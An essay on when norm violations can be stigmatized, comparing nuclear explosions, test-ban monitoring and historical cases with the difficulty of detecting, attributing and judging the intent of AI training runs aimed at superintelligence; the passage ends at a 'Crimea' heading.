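# Visibility, attribution and intent: when a violation can be stigmatized, from nuclear explosions to AI training runs

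## Norms, stigma and the three conditions

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber dropped a nuclear weapon on Hiroshima. The explosion destroyed most of the city and killed tens of thousands of people that day. About sixteen hours later the White House released a statement in which President Truman named the city, said that an American aircraft had dropped the bomb, and threatened more attacks. The statement made clear what had happened, who had done it and that it was deliberate. Even without the announcement, the blast and fallout would have revealed the attack.

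A company that trains a large AI model leaves no such trace. Tens of thousands of chips run for weeks or months in a warehouse-like building, which looks much the same from the road as when those chips are answering customers' questions. The product is a file of numbers, which the company can sell access to or keep to itself. An outsider may know who owns the building but not whether a training run is under way, who is renting the chips, or what the finished model is for.

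Disgrace is one of the main ways to enforce rules against dangerous acts, especially between states, which have no police force over them. A common argument holds that disgrace requires a violation that outsiders can see, trace to someone and recognise as deliberate. A nuclear attack meets all three conditions, while a bid for superintelligence supposedly meets none. Such a bid is a deliberate effort to build AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every task, especially to gain power over others. The main rival view is that shared disapproval matters more than clear facts. Both sides use terms that need defining first.

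### Norm, stigma, taboo

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. It differs from a habit in that people disapprove when someone breaks it, rather than merely being surprised. Stigma is the lasting disgrace of being seen as a violator, which makes an actor lose standing, partners or support. Criticism, such as an angry speech at the United Nations, becomes stigma if people continue to see the actor as a violator and other governments, firms or voters act on that view.

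A taboo is a norm of unusual force. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes it as a prohibition, typically on doing, saying or touching something, that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. She defines the nuclear taboo as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". In her account, the taboo is the belief that such use would be wrong, not the record of non-use. Political and military leaders already spoke of a taboo in the early 1950s, when that record was only a few years long. A long record could also result from luck or fear, without any moral belief. Some scholars explain non-use by deterrence, arguing that leaders held back because they expected retaliation.

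Stigma can attach to a thing as well as to an actor. According to *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a webinar summary from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Tannenwald thinks the disarmament movement's most important contribution is stigmatizing the bomb by arguing that it is not "just another weapon". A government that then used one would take on the weapon's stigma.

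Tannenwald also calls the taboo a "bright line" norm, because any use of a nuclear weapon, whatever its size, would immediately put everyone in a new world. The physics did not require such a strict rule. Military tradition treated technology as morally neutral and judged a weapon by how people used it. The stricter view that any use is wrong prevailed only after a long political struggle, and it lets observers judge a use without arguing about its purpose.

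The nuclear taboo is also narrower than the comparison with AI suggests. It covers only use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states hold nuclear weapons, pending disarmament, and prepare openly to use them. A norm against a bid for superintelligence would have to prohibit building it. The closest nuclear equivalent is the norm against secret weapons programmes, which are harder to stigmatize than a detonation because governments have hidden some of them for years.

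### Stigma beside law and threats

A legal authority imposes punishment through a procedure that requires some standard of proof, and the punishment ends when the offender has paid the fine or served the sentence. Stigma comes from onlookers, who each decide how much evidence is enough, and nobody has the authority to end it. Punishment and stigma often occur separately, as when a driver gets a parking fine without disgrace or a firm ruins its reputation without breaking a law.

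Stigma and legal prohibition have also differed for nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not say definitively whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. Tannenwald recounts that American legal analyses continued to defend some uses as lawful while opprobrium spread to every kind of nuclear weapon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, explicitly prohibits its members from using them, so her statement that no treaty does so is out of date. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

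Deterrence by threat differs from both. One side announces what it will do if the other acts, and the other weighs that punishment against the gain. Neither needs to think the act wrong. David Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes such a threat for AI through a public agreement that whoever defects to build superintelligence should suffer a punishment larger than the advantage gained. Manheim counts the future AI system itself among the possible enforcers, since it would learn from the agreement how to remedy the defection that created it.

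In practice an actor may fear disgrace as one more bad consequence, and stigma then works much as a threat does. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an article from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, distinguishes two ways the nuclear taboo can restrain a leader. The leader may worry about the reputational or political consequences of breaking it, or may believe that using such a weapon would be abhorrent. Visibility matters more to the first kind of restraint, which weakens if the leader expects nobody to find out, whereas moral conviction can restrain a leader even in secret.

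### Observability, attribution and intent

Observability is how likely outsiders are to learn that an act took place. Attribution means tying the act to a particular person, firm or state that others can hold responsible. Intent is what the actor meant to do, as far as others can establish it.

Suppose a farm sells eggs from an unattended roadside table with a cash box, and everyone in the village knows to pay for what they take. On Monday a woman takes twelve eggs and deliberately pays for only six. She is the only customer that day, so anyone who knew of the shortfall would know whom to blame and for what. But the farmer never counts the eggs, so observability fails. On Tuesday the farmer finds the box levered open and empty. The theft is clearly deliberate, but forty people have walked past, so attribution fails. On Wednesday a neighbour sees the postman drive off with a tray of eggs without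 paying. The act and the actor are known, but his intent is unclear, because he may have had no change on him and mean to pay tomorrow.

The postman's case is harder than the others because doubt about his purpose is also doubt about whether he did anything wrong. Taking eggs without paying at once is theft only if he doesn't intend to pay later. Similarly, a bid for superintelligence is defined by reference to what the developer is trying to achieve, so a dispute about intent is also a dispute about whether a violation occurred. Under the nuclear taboo, by contrast, any deliberate first use is a violation whatever its aim, and observers need to know about intent mainly to rule out an accident.

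All three conditions can be met in part, and evidence can arrive late. A farmer who learns in the autumn about a theft in the spring may still stop greeting the thief. The three conditions are not enough by themselves, because onlookers also have to share the belief that the act is wrong. At Hiroshima the act was visible, the United States had claimed it and no one doubted that it was deliberate, but no nuclear taboo existed yet. Tannenwald recounts that as late as 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons.

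### Training runs, compute and dual use

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets or improves those numbers. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the training reinforces whatever led to success.

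Engineers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose details the company published, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

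How long a training run takes depends on the speed of the chips. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 H100s need about ten weeks for a run of Llama's size. Data centers mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, counting a chip that does the work of two and a half H100s as 2.5. H100-equivalents measure how fast a site can compute, while FLOP measure the total computation used in a run.

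A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times that amount. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Their weakness is that the number of operations does not show what the computation is for.

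Training runs involve largely the same operations whatever their purpose. A company that wants to sell a better programming assistant trains a model to write and repair software, and the same skill would let a model help design its own successor. The chips, the training methods and most of the data would serve either purpose, and one company may well pursue both with a single model. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but the level of uranium enrichment gives some indication of which is intended. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons generally call for about 90%. Training runs have no known equivalent. Size comes closest, but it is a poor indicator because developers also use very large runs to make ordinary commercial products.

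### No binding rule yet

As of early December 2026, no binding international rule forbids trying to build superintelligence. Governments have issued declarations instead, most of them in the past three months. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission but not from the United States or China. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November, promises a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. For the United Nations, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok,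 Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists an ethics recommendation, a global dialogue and a scientific panel. Even on autonomous weapons, where the campaign for a treaty is much older, it describes a binding instrument as still under discussion.

The two leading AI powers have agreed on less than some of the wording suggests. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI beyond human ability, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* explains. On 19 November the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence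 without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific commitment, reported a day later in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns military decisions, not the development of more capable models.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calls on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The same text records that President Trump, at the UN that week, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. So in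 arguments about superintelligence, "violation" usually means the breach of a proposed norm. A laboratory that pursued recursive self-improvement now would defy Aguirre's demand but break no treaty. The phrase "under human control" has wide support. The 22 signatories use similar words, and Xi Jinping urged the same at the White House, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But governments have not yet agreed which acts by a developer would violate it.

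## The view that stigma needs a clear violation

Governments need to agree on which acts break a norm because condemning a violator is risky. A government that criticises a powerful state risks losing trade, arms supplies and support on other issues, and sanctions also hurt its own exporters. Acting alone also has little effect on the violator. When thirty governments act together, each risks less and the violator loses far more. So before acting, a government wants to know both what happened and whether other governments will see it the same way.

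Suppose five countries buy gas from a sixth, which they suspect of breaking a treaty. A boycott hurts the seller only if at least four of the five join. A buyer gains 1, on net, from joining a successful boycott and loses 4 from joining a failed one, because the seller retaliates against the few who tried. A buyer therefore joins only if it thinks the chance that at least three others will join is above 80%. All five may be privately convinced of the seller's guilt and still do nothing, because each doubts that the others are convinced. A classified intelligence report does little to remove that doubt, but a televised mushroom cloud does, since each buyer knows that the other four have seen it too.

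### Schelling's bright line

A discrete, unmistakable act gives onlookers a common point at which to react, and the nuclear taboo marks that point unusually clearly. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, traced the taboo to a shared belief that nuclear weapons of any size differ in kind from all other weapons. By about 1960 engineers could build nuclear bombs weaker than the largest conventional ones, and some military planners thought the taboo should not apply to these. Why not allow a small nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea? Many people felt that anyone who had to ask would not understand the answer. Others argued for refusing even small nuclear weapons, as a recovering alcoholic refuses even one small drink, because once armies used them they would find no natural stopping place before the largest.

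The conviction also covered explosions that had nothing to do with war. Engineers had proposed blasting canals and harbours with nuclear charges, and in the 1970s some suggested generating electricity from the steam of tiny thermonuclear explosions in caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the power scheme unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they objected because they thought even useful nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way. The decisive argument against the canals was that blasting them would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

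Schelling was mainly explaining why governments hold back and how a small nuclear war might grow. But the same line also means that onlookers don't have to argue about purpose. Schelling came close to saying so when he argued for a treaty against nuclear tests. He thought that if nearly 200 nations ratified it, any state that later used a nuclear weapon would be condemned as "the violator of the legacy of Hiroshima".

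Some theorists would call the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a focal point, a solution that people converge on without conferring because it stands out. Tannenwald accepts part of this but objects that nothing stands out by nature, and that people had to fight for this line. Schelling's own history supports her, since it recounts that in 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the distinction false and wanted to get rid of the taboo. The line's clarity therefore cannot explain where the disapproval came from, though it can explain why a violator would have had so little room to dispute the facts once people disapproved. Tannenwald adds that each new treaty restricting nuclear weapons creates another forum in which a government would have to defend using them, which raises the burden of proof on the user.

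Sharp lines also encourage states to follow the letter of a limit rather than its purpose. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese raids started from North Korea. So Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Both sides kept to a boundary that everyone could see, even though the raids really began in Manchuria.

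### How monitors detect a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. It has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway, using four technologies. The treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

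Seismic stations record the waves that an underground explosion sends through rock. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to judge the cause, and they work out the location from the arrival times at several stations. Software detects a signal by comparing the average ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one, and it reports an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) states that the sensitivity of an array grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so sixteen instruments can in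 theory pick up a signal a quarter as strong as one instrument needs.

Hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the oceans, where sound can travel thousands of kilometres. Infrasound stations detect blasts in the atmosphere by measuring pressure waves too low in frequency for humans to hear. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters and test it for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases such as xenon. The wind may take days or weeks to carry these particles and gases to a station, but they can show whether an explosion was nuclear, which the other three technologies often cannot do. A chemical explosion can shake the ground as a small nuclear one does, but it does not produce the radioactive debris of fission.

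More than twenty seismic stations of the unfinished network registered North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, although its yield was below one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), which is small for a nuclear weapon. North Korea had also announced the test. The UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later, before a station in northern Canada picked up xenon from the explosion. The clear violation made fast, joint condemnation possible, as the view predicts, but the condemnation did not stop North Korea from testing five more times.

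A nuclear explosion can usually be attributed from its location, because only a handful of states can build a nuclear weapon and an explosion beneath a state's own test site leaves no other plausible suspect. A large nuclear yield is also strong evidence of intent, because designers build warheads so that a crash or a fire, which might set off the conventional explosive at one point, will not start a nuclear explosion. The purpose of the explosion does not matter under the test-ban treaty, which bans peaceful explosions too. This rules out the defence India gave for its 1974 test, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

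### Vela and Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, one of a series built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern. The fireball gives off a burst of light lasting about a thousandth of a second, the shock wave then hides the fireball by making the surrounding air opaque, and a longer flash follows when the air clears. Vela satellites had recorded the pattern dozens of times before, always from a real test. The 1979 signal suggested an explosion of two or three kilotons.

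Nobody found radioactive debris that settled the matter. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors did not match in the usual way, and the panel thought the cause might be sunlight reflected from debris after a tiny meteoroid struck the satellite. Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, pointing to underwater sounds consistent with a blast. Suspicion fell on Israel, perhaps with South African help. Both countries had joined the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests. South Africa denied responsibility, Israel has never acknowledged a test, and no government penalized either country over the flash.

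The outcome fits the view that stigma needs attribution, but imperfectly, because there was also doubt about whether anything had exploded, so observability was incomplete too. The American government also had reason to avoid a firm conclusion. Six months earlier, President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, which a finding against Israel would have put at risk. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon, which is more than his administration said in public. Better evidence might not have made Washington willing to act, but it would have made inaction much harder to defend.

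In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The deaths were certain, but their cause was hidden. When the United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it from infected animals, so the explanation was plausible, and some Western scientists accepted it for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, attributed it to the military. Two years later the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory in the days before they fell ill.

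Even prompt proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1975, allows states to keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Nobody thought the leak was deliberate. The violation was the weapons programme behind it, and to prove that, outsiders had to know what the laboratory was for. American officials kept repeating their suspicions during the 1980s. This added to distrust of Moscow but led to no broad condemnation, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the facts were clear.

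### Tests too small to identify

The present network did not apply to either case from 1979, because one preceded it and the other involved microbes. A suspected Chinese test is a harder case for anyone who thinks nuclear acts are easy to see. DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it to hide it from seismic monitors. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty. China called the accusation groundless.

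The test-ban organisation responded twice. On the day of the speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited this statement to defend China. On 17 February an American official gave a precise time, 9:18 a.m. GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18. He said that it can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far below that level, so the data could not establish their cause. The two statements are consistent, but the first was easy to present as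 clearing China, even though the network could not have identified a test that small.

The signal was faint by any standard. RCTWG (2026), an earthquake and tsunami group in northern California, notes that the ten tests known to have taken place at Lop Nur, China's main test site, between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times more ground motion, so the 2020 event shook the ground about 140 times less than the weakest of those ten. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists have used the relation

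m ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. They fitted it to much larger Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, so at this size it gives only a rough idea. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT, the same order as the State Department's estimate of 10 tonnes.

The true yield could have been much larger if China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The empty space lowers the pressure on the surrounding rock, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report, which estimates that decoupling reduces the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, the kind found at Lop Nur, and by up to 70 in salt. An apparent 10 tonnes could therefore have been 200 to 400 tonnes. Kitov calculates that a cavity with a radius of roughly 20 metres might hide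 even a one-kiloton explosion from the seismometers, although radioactive gas could still escape through cracks and reveal it.

Specialists disagree about what the signal was. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found strong compressional waves, which point towards an explosion. But its head of seismology told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it, and that a natural event remained possible. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, is more confident. It argues that the pair of signals matches a blast followed by the collapse of its cavity, though it still calls the evidence inconclusive. CTBTO's published locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If they were exact, a single cavity could not have produced both signals,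 but for signals this weak the estimates may be off by tens of kilometres. NORSAR's caution seems more justified than SWP's confidence.

Two searches for further evidence found none. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of past events in the same area. It found 30 small events across the wider region, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining and other industry, and Kitov identified none as a nuclear test. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, studied satellite images of the test site and found no signs of a test on that day, though a well-hidden test might have left none.

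Attribution is not in doubt at Lop Nur, but it is uncertain whether a prohibited explosion took place. The treaty prohibits any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows experiments with nuclear material that stop short of one. Both kinds of work involve tunnels, boreholes and cables, and SWP points out that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites. Intent is also open to dispute. SWP does not rule out an accident in 2020, although that explanation holds only if the event was isolated.

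So nuclear tests are clear violations only above a certain size, but smaller tests still matter. According to the Academy's report, tests of less than 100 tonnes can help a state to check the safety of its warheads and develop simple fission devices, and tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton can help it to improve warhead designs. The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, stresses that these cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. The United States is trying to improve detection. On 30 September, it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled blast, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

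The accusation has so far brought China little visible disgrace. On 17 February, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government had confirmed it. A week later, an American official presented declassified details in Geneva and urged other countries to press China and Russia harder, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The claim still had no independent confirmation in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Much of the argument had shifted to the United States itself. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the country would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and China dismissed the accusation as a pretext for doing so.

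The contrast with the five days that the Security Council needed in 2006 is good evidence that unclear facts slow condemnation. The comparison isn't clean, though, because China is far more powerful than North Korea, holds a veto in the Security Council, and faced an accuser who was also threatening to test.

DiNanno also claimed that China hid the tests because it knew they broke its commitments. If that is right, the norm did affect China's behaviour, but by making it hide its tests and keep them small. *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in what it calls hybrid conflict, such as covert cyberattacks and disinformation. Faesen and colleagues argue that Russia and China design such operations to escape detection and to stay below the level at which other states would respond. They also found that exposing the operations had a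 drawback, because the burden of proof for accusations rose after Western governments published detailed evidence of Russian cyber operations against elections.

### Putting numbers on doubt

A simple model shows how much these doubts could matter to a government that is thinking of breaking a norm. Let S be the full cost of stigma, which the government would bear if everyone knew exactly what it had done. Then

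expected stigma = S × d × a × i

where d is the chance that outsiders detect the act, a the chance that they trace it to the right actor once they have detected it, and i the chance that they can then prove intent. The chances multiply because each step depends on the one before. Nobody can trace an act that nobody has noticed.

Two hypothetical governments would each gain 10 units from a violation. The first is considering an open nuclear attack, and the second a secret bid for superintelligence. For stigma alone to offset the gain, S must be at least 10 divided by the product of the three chances. The first two rows of the table give invented chances for the two governments, and the other rows vary the second government's chances.

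| Case | Detection | Attribution | Intent | Product | Full cost needed to offset a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 10.4 |
| Bid for superintelligence | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 89 |
| The same bid, certain detection | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 63 |
| The same bid, certain detection and attribution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 50 |
| The same bid, intent twice as easy to prove | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 45 |

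For the nuclear attack, the disgrace need only slightly outweigh the gain. For the secret bid, it must be almost nine times as large as the gain, mainly because the chance of proving intent is low. Detection and attribution are both more likely than not, and making both certain would reduce the required disgrace less than raising the chance of proving intent from 0.2 to 0.4.

All these chances are guesses, because there is no record of bids for superintelligence from which to estimate them. With an intent figure of 0.6, the required S would fall from 89 to about 30. S is also fixed in the model, but the disgrace may grow if the violator turns out to have lied, and it can shrink if the truth comes out as late as it did in Sverdlovsk. A high product of the chances does not guarantee a high S either, since some violations that everyone saw have brought very little stigma. DiNanno quoted the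 strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that what counts after detection is whether the violator suffers political and military consequences.

False accusations weaken the incentive further, because a state that may be blamed anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose a government that keeps the rule still has a 5% chance of the same disgrace because others mistake an innocent project for a violation. Breaking the rule then raises that chance only to about 11%, and the full harm from disgrace must reach roughly 160 to offset the gain. Looser standards of proof would catch more violators, but they could also weaken the incentive if they caught too many innocent states.

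The formula also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails, but real onlookers hold degrees of belief and may not act until they are sure enough. Experiments on how people punish under doubt could show how sure they need to be. The gas buyers would not act until each was more than 80% confident that three others would join. If governments likewise wait until they are 80% sure of a violation, a state that can keep their confidence at 60% suffers no stigma, however bad the act. But a rival that already distrusts the state may condemn it on much weaker evidence.

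## The view that shared disapproval matters more than clear facts

A government that sees nothing wrong with an act will not condemn it, however strong the evidence. Even a government that disapproves needs a reason to accept the drawbacks of saying so. In Review of Democracy's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2024), an interview, the political scientist Rochelle Terman says one such reason is the approval of an audience. Someone who scolds a stranger for dropping litter in a park may not expect the stranger to pick it up, but may enjoy the approval of bystanders who dislike litter. Governments likewise shame violators partly to please voters at home or audiences abroad. They can win that approval only if the audience already disapproves of the act. If nobody in the park minded litter, scolding the stranger would win no approval, even if everyone had clearly seen who dropped it.

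In the formula S × d × a × i, S is the full disgrace a violator could suffer. If nobody disapproves of an act, S is close to zero, and even perfect information makes almost no difference. Both sides can accept the formula, because doubling S raises the expected disgrace as much as doubling the product of the three chances. They disagree about whether disapproval or clear facts are lacking, and which is easier to supply.

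### A taboo that came after the facts

It was clear from the start that the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki deliberately, and most Americans approved. Tannenwald puts their approval at about 86% in surveys soon after the war, but by 1994 it had fallen to slightly more than 50%. She thinks growing aversion to nuclear weapons may explain the change, along with fading racism towards the Japanese.

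In her account, people and governments without nuclear weapons did much to create the taboo. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, asked a new commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. Two years later another UN commission put nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons into a single category, "weapons of mass destruction", which set the bomb apart from ordinary explosives. In 1950 about 500 million people signed the Stockholm appeal to ban the bomb. Communists led that campaign, and it suited the Soviet Union, whose large army made it less dependent on nuclear weapons than the United States. But the campaign also drew wide support from non-communists. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists, churches, students and housewives in North America, Western Europe and Japan joined a mass movement against nuclear weapons. From 1961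 the countries outside both Cold War blocs used their new majority in the General Assembly to call for a ban on using nuclear weapons.

The American government tried to weaken the taboo. In the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to reduce the "moral stigma" on atomic weapons, and that October the Eisenhower administration decided to treat them as available for use like other munitions. For several years Dulles argued in speeches and articles against the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, but the campaign failed. In May 1957 he told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had been. Neither he nor Eisenhower shared the taboo, but they gave way because so many other people did.

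Disapproval also depended more on the category of weapon than on the harm it would cause. In 1977 and 1978 protesters campaigned against the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon with less blast and more radiation, and President Carter decided not to go ahead with it. Tannenwald notes that the bomb was hardly more inhumane than the warheads the United States already had. Opponents feared it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable.

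Those who think clear facts come first can reply that the movements spread facts as well as disapproval. After the war General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, and the War Department played down the evidence of radiation sickness in Japan, apparently because they feared a comparison with poison gas. So the Americans who approved of the bombings in 1945 knew about the blast but little about the radiation. By July 1953 scientists had found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in animal bones and milk products, and peace groups publicised the danger while the government suppressed information about it. This is a good reply, but it explains the protests against testing better than it explains why people rejected even a small weapon used far from any city.

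Another objection is that there may have been no taboo to explain. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders kept out of prudence because they worried about setting a precedent. If he is right, the movements mattered less. Dulles's behaviour counts against this, because if he had thought restraint was simply prudent, he would not have spent years as secretary of state trying to remove the obstacle to using the weapons. The outcome still depended partly on luck. Truman treated the bomb as a special weapon from the start and kept it out of military custody, and Tannenwald thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

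### How states answer disgrace

Even strong disapproval does not guarantee that a state will be stigmatized, because the accused state can respond. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, divides stigmatization into four steps. Other states label the offender, attach a stereotype to the label, separate themselves from the offender, and then treat it worse. She calls the states that do this the "audience of normals". This group's membership changes from case to case, and the group can break up.

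West Germany accepted its stigma. In 1945, orders at first barred the American occupiers from speaking even to German children. Over the following decades, German leaders acknowledged their country's crimes, built memorials and bound Germany to European institutions. By 2007 the stigma had changed so much that when Poland's prime minister cited Polish war dead in an argument over EU voting rights, other governments criticised Poland for living in the past.

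Austria rejected the stigma that the other fourteen EU governments placed on it in 2000. That February, the far-right Freedom Party, whose leader Jörg Haider had praised Hitler's employment policies, entered the Austrian government. The fourteen governments cut back their diplomatic contacts with Austria, and at a summit in Portugal the leaders skipped the usual group photograph because some of them did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. Austria replied that it shared Europe's democratic values and that its voters had chosen their government lawfully. Denmark and other small countries began to sympathise because they disliked the idea of the EU judging national elections. After seven months, a panel of three "wise men" recommended lifting the sanctions, and the fourteen governments agreed, although the Freedom Party was still in office.

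Cuba turned its stigma into a source of pride. The United States imposed a trade embargo after Fidel Castro's revolution and pressed its allies to join. Castro's government presented its defiance as proof of independence and built alliances across the Third World. Since 1992, large majorities in the UN General Assembly have called for an end to the embargo almost every year, leaving the United States more isolated on the question than Cuba.

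The basic facts were public in all three cases. Adler-Nissen argues that an accused state's response depends on how far it shares the norm and how much power it has. A poor country that needs foreign help may have to accept the judgement, whereas a very powerful one may feel able to ignore it. This makes a bid for superintelligence harder to stigmatize, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are also the two countries best able to withstand disapproval. But a private company has customers, investors and staff who can leave, so it may be easier to shame than the government behind it.

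### Crimea

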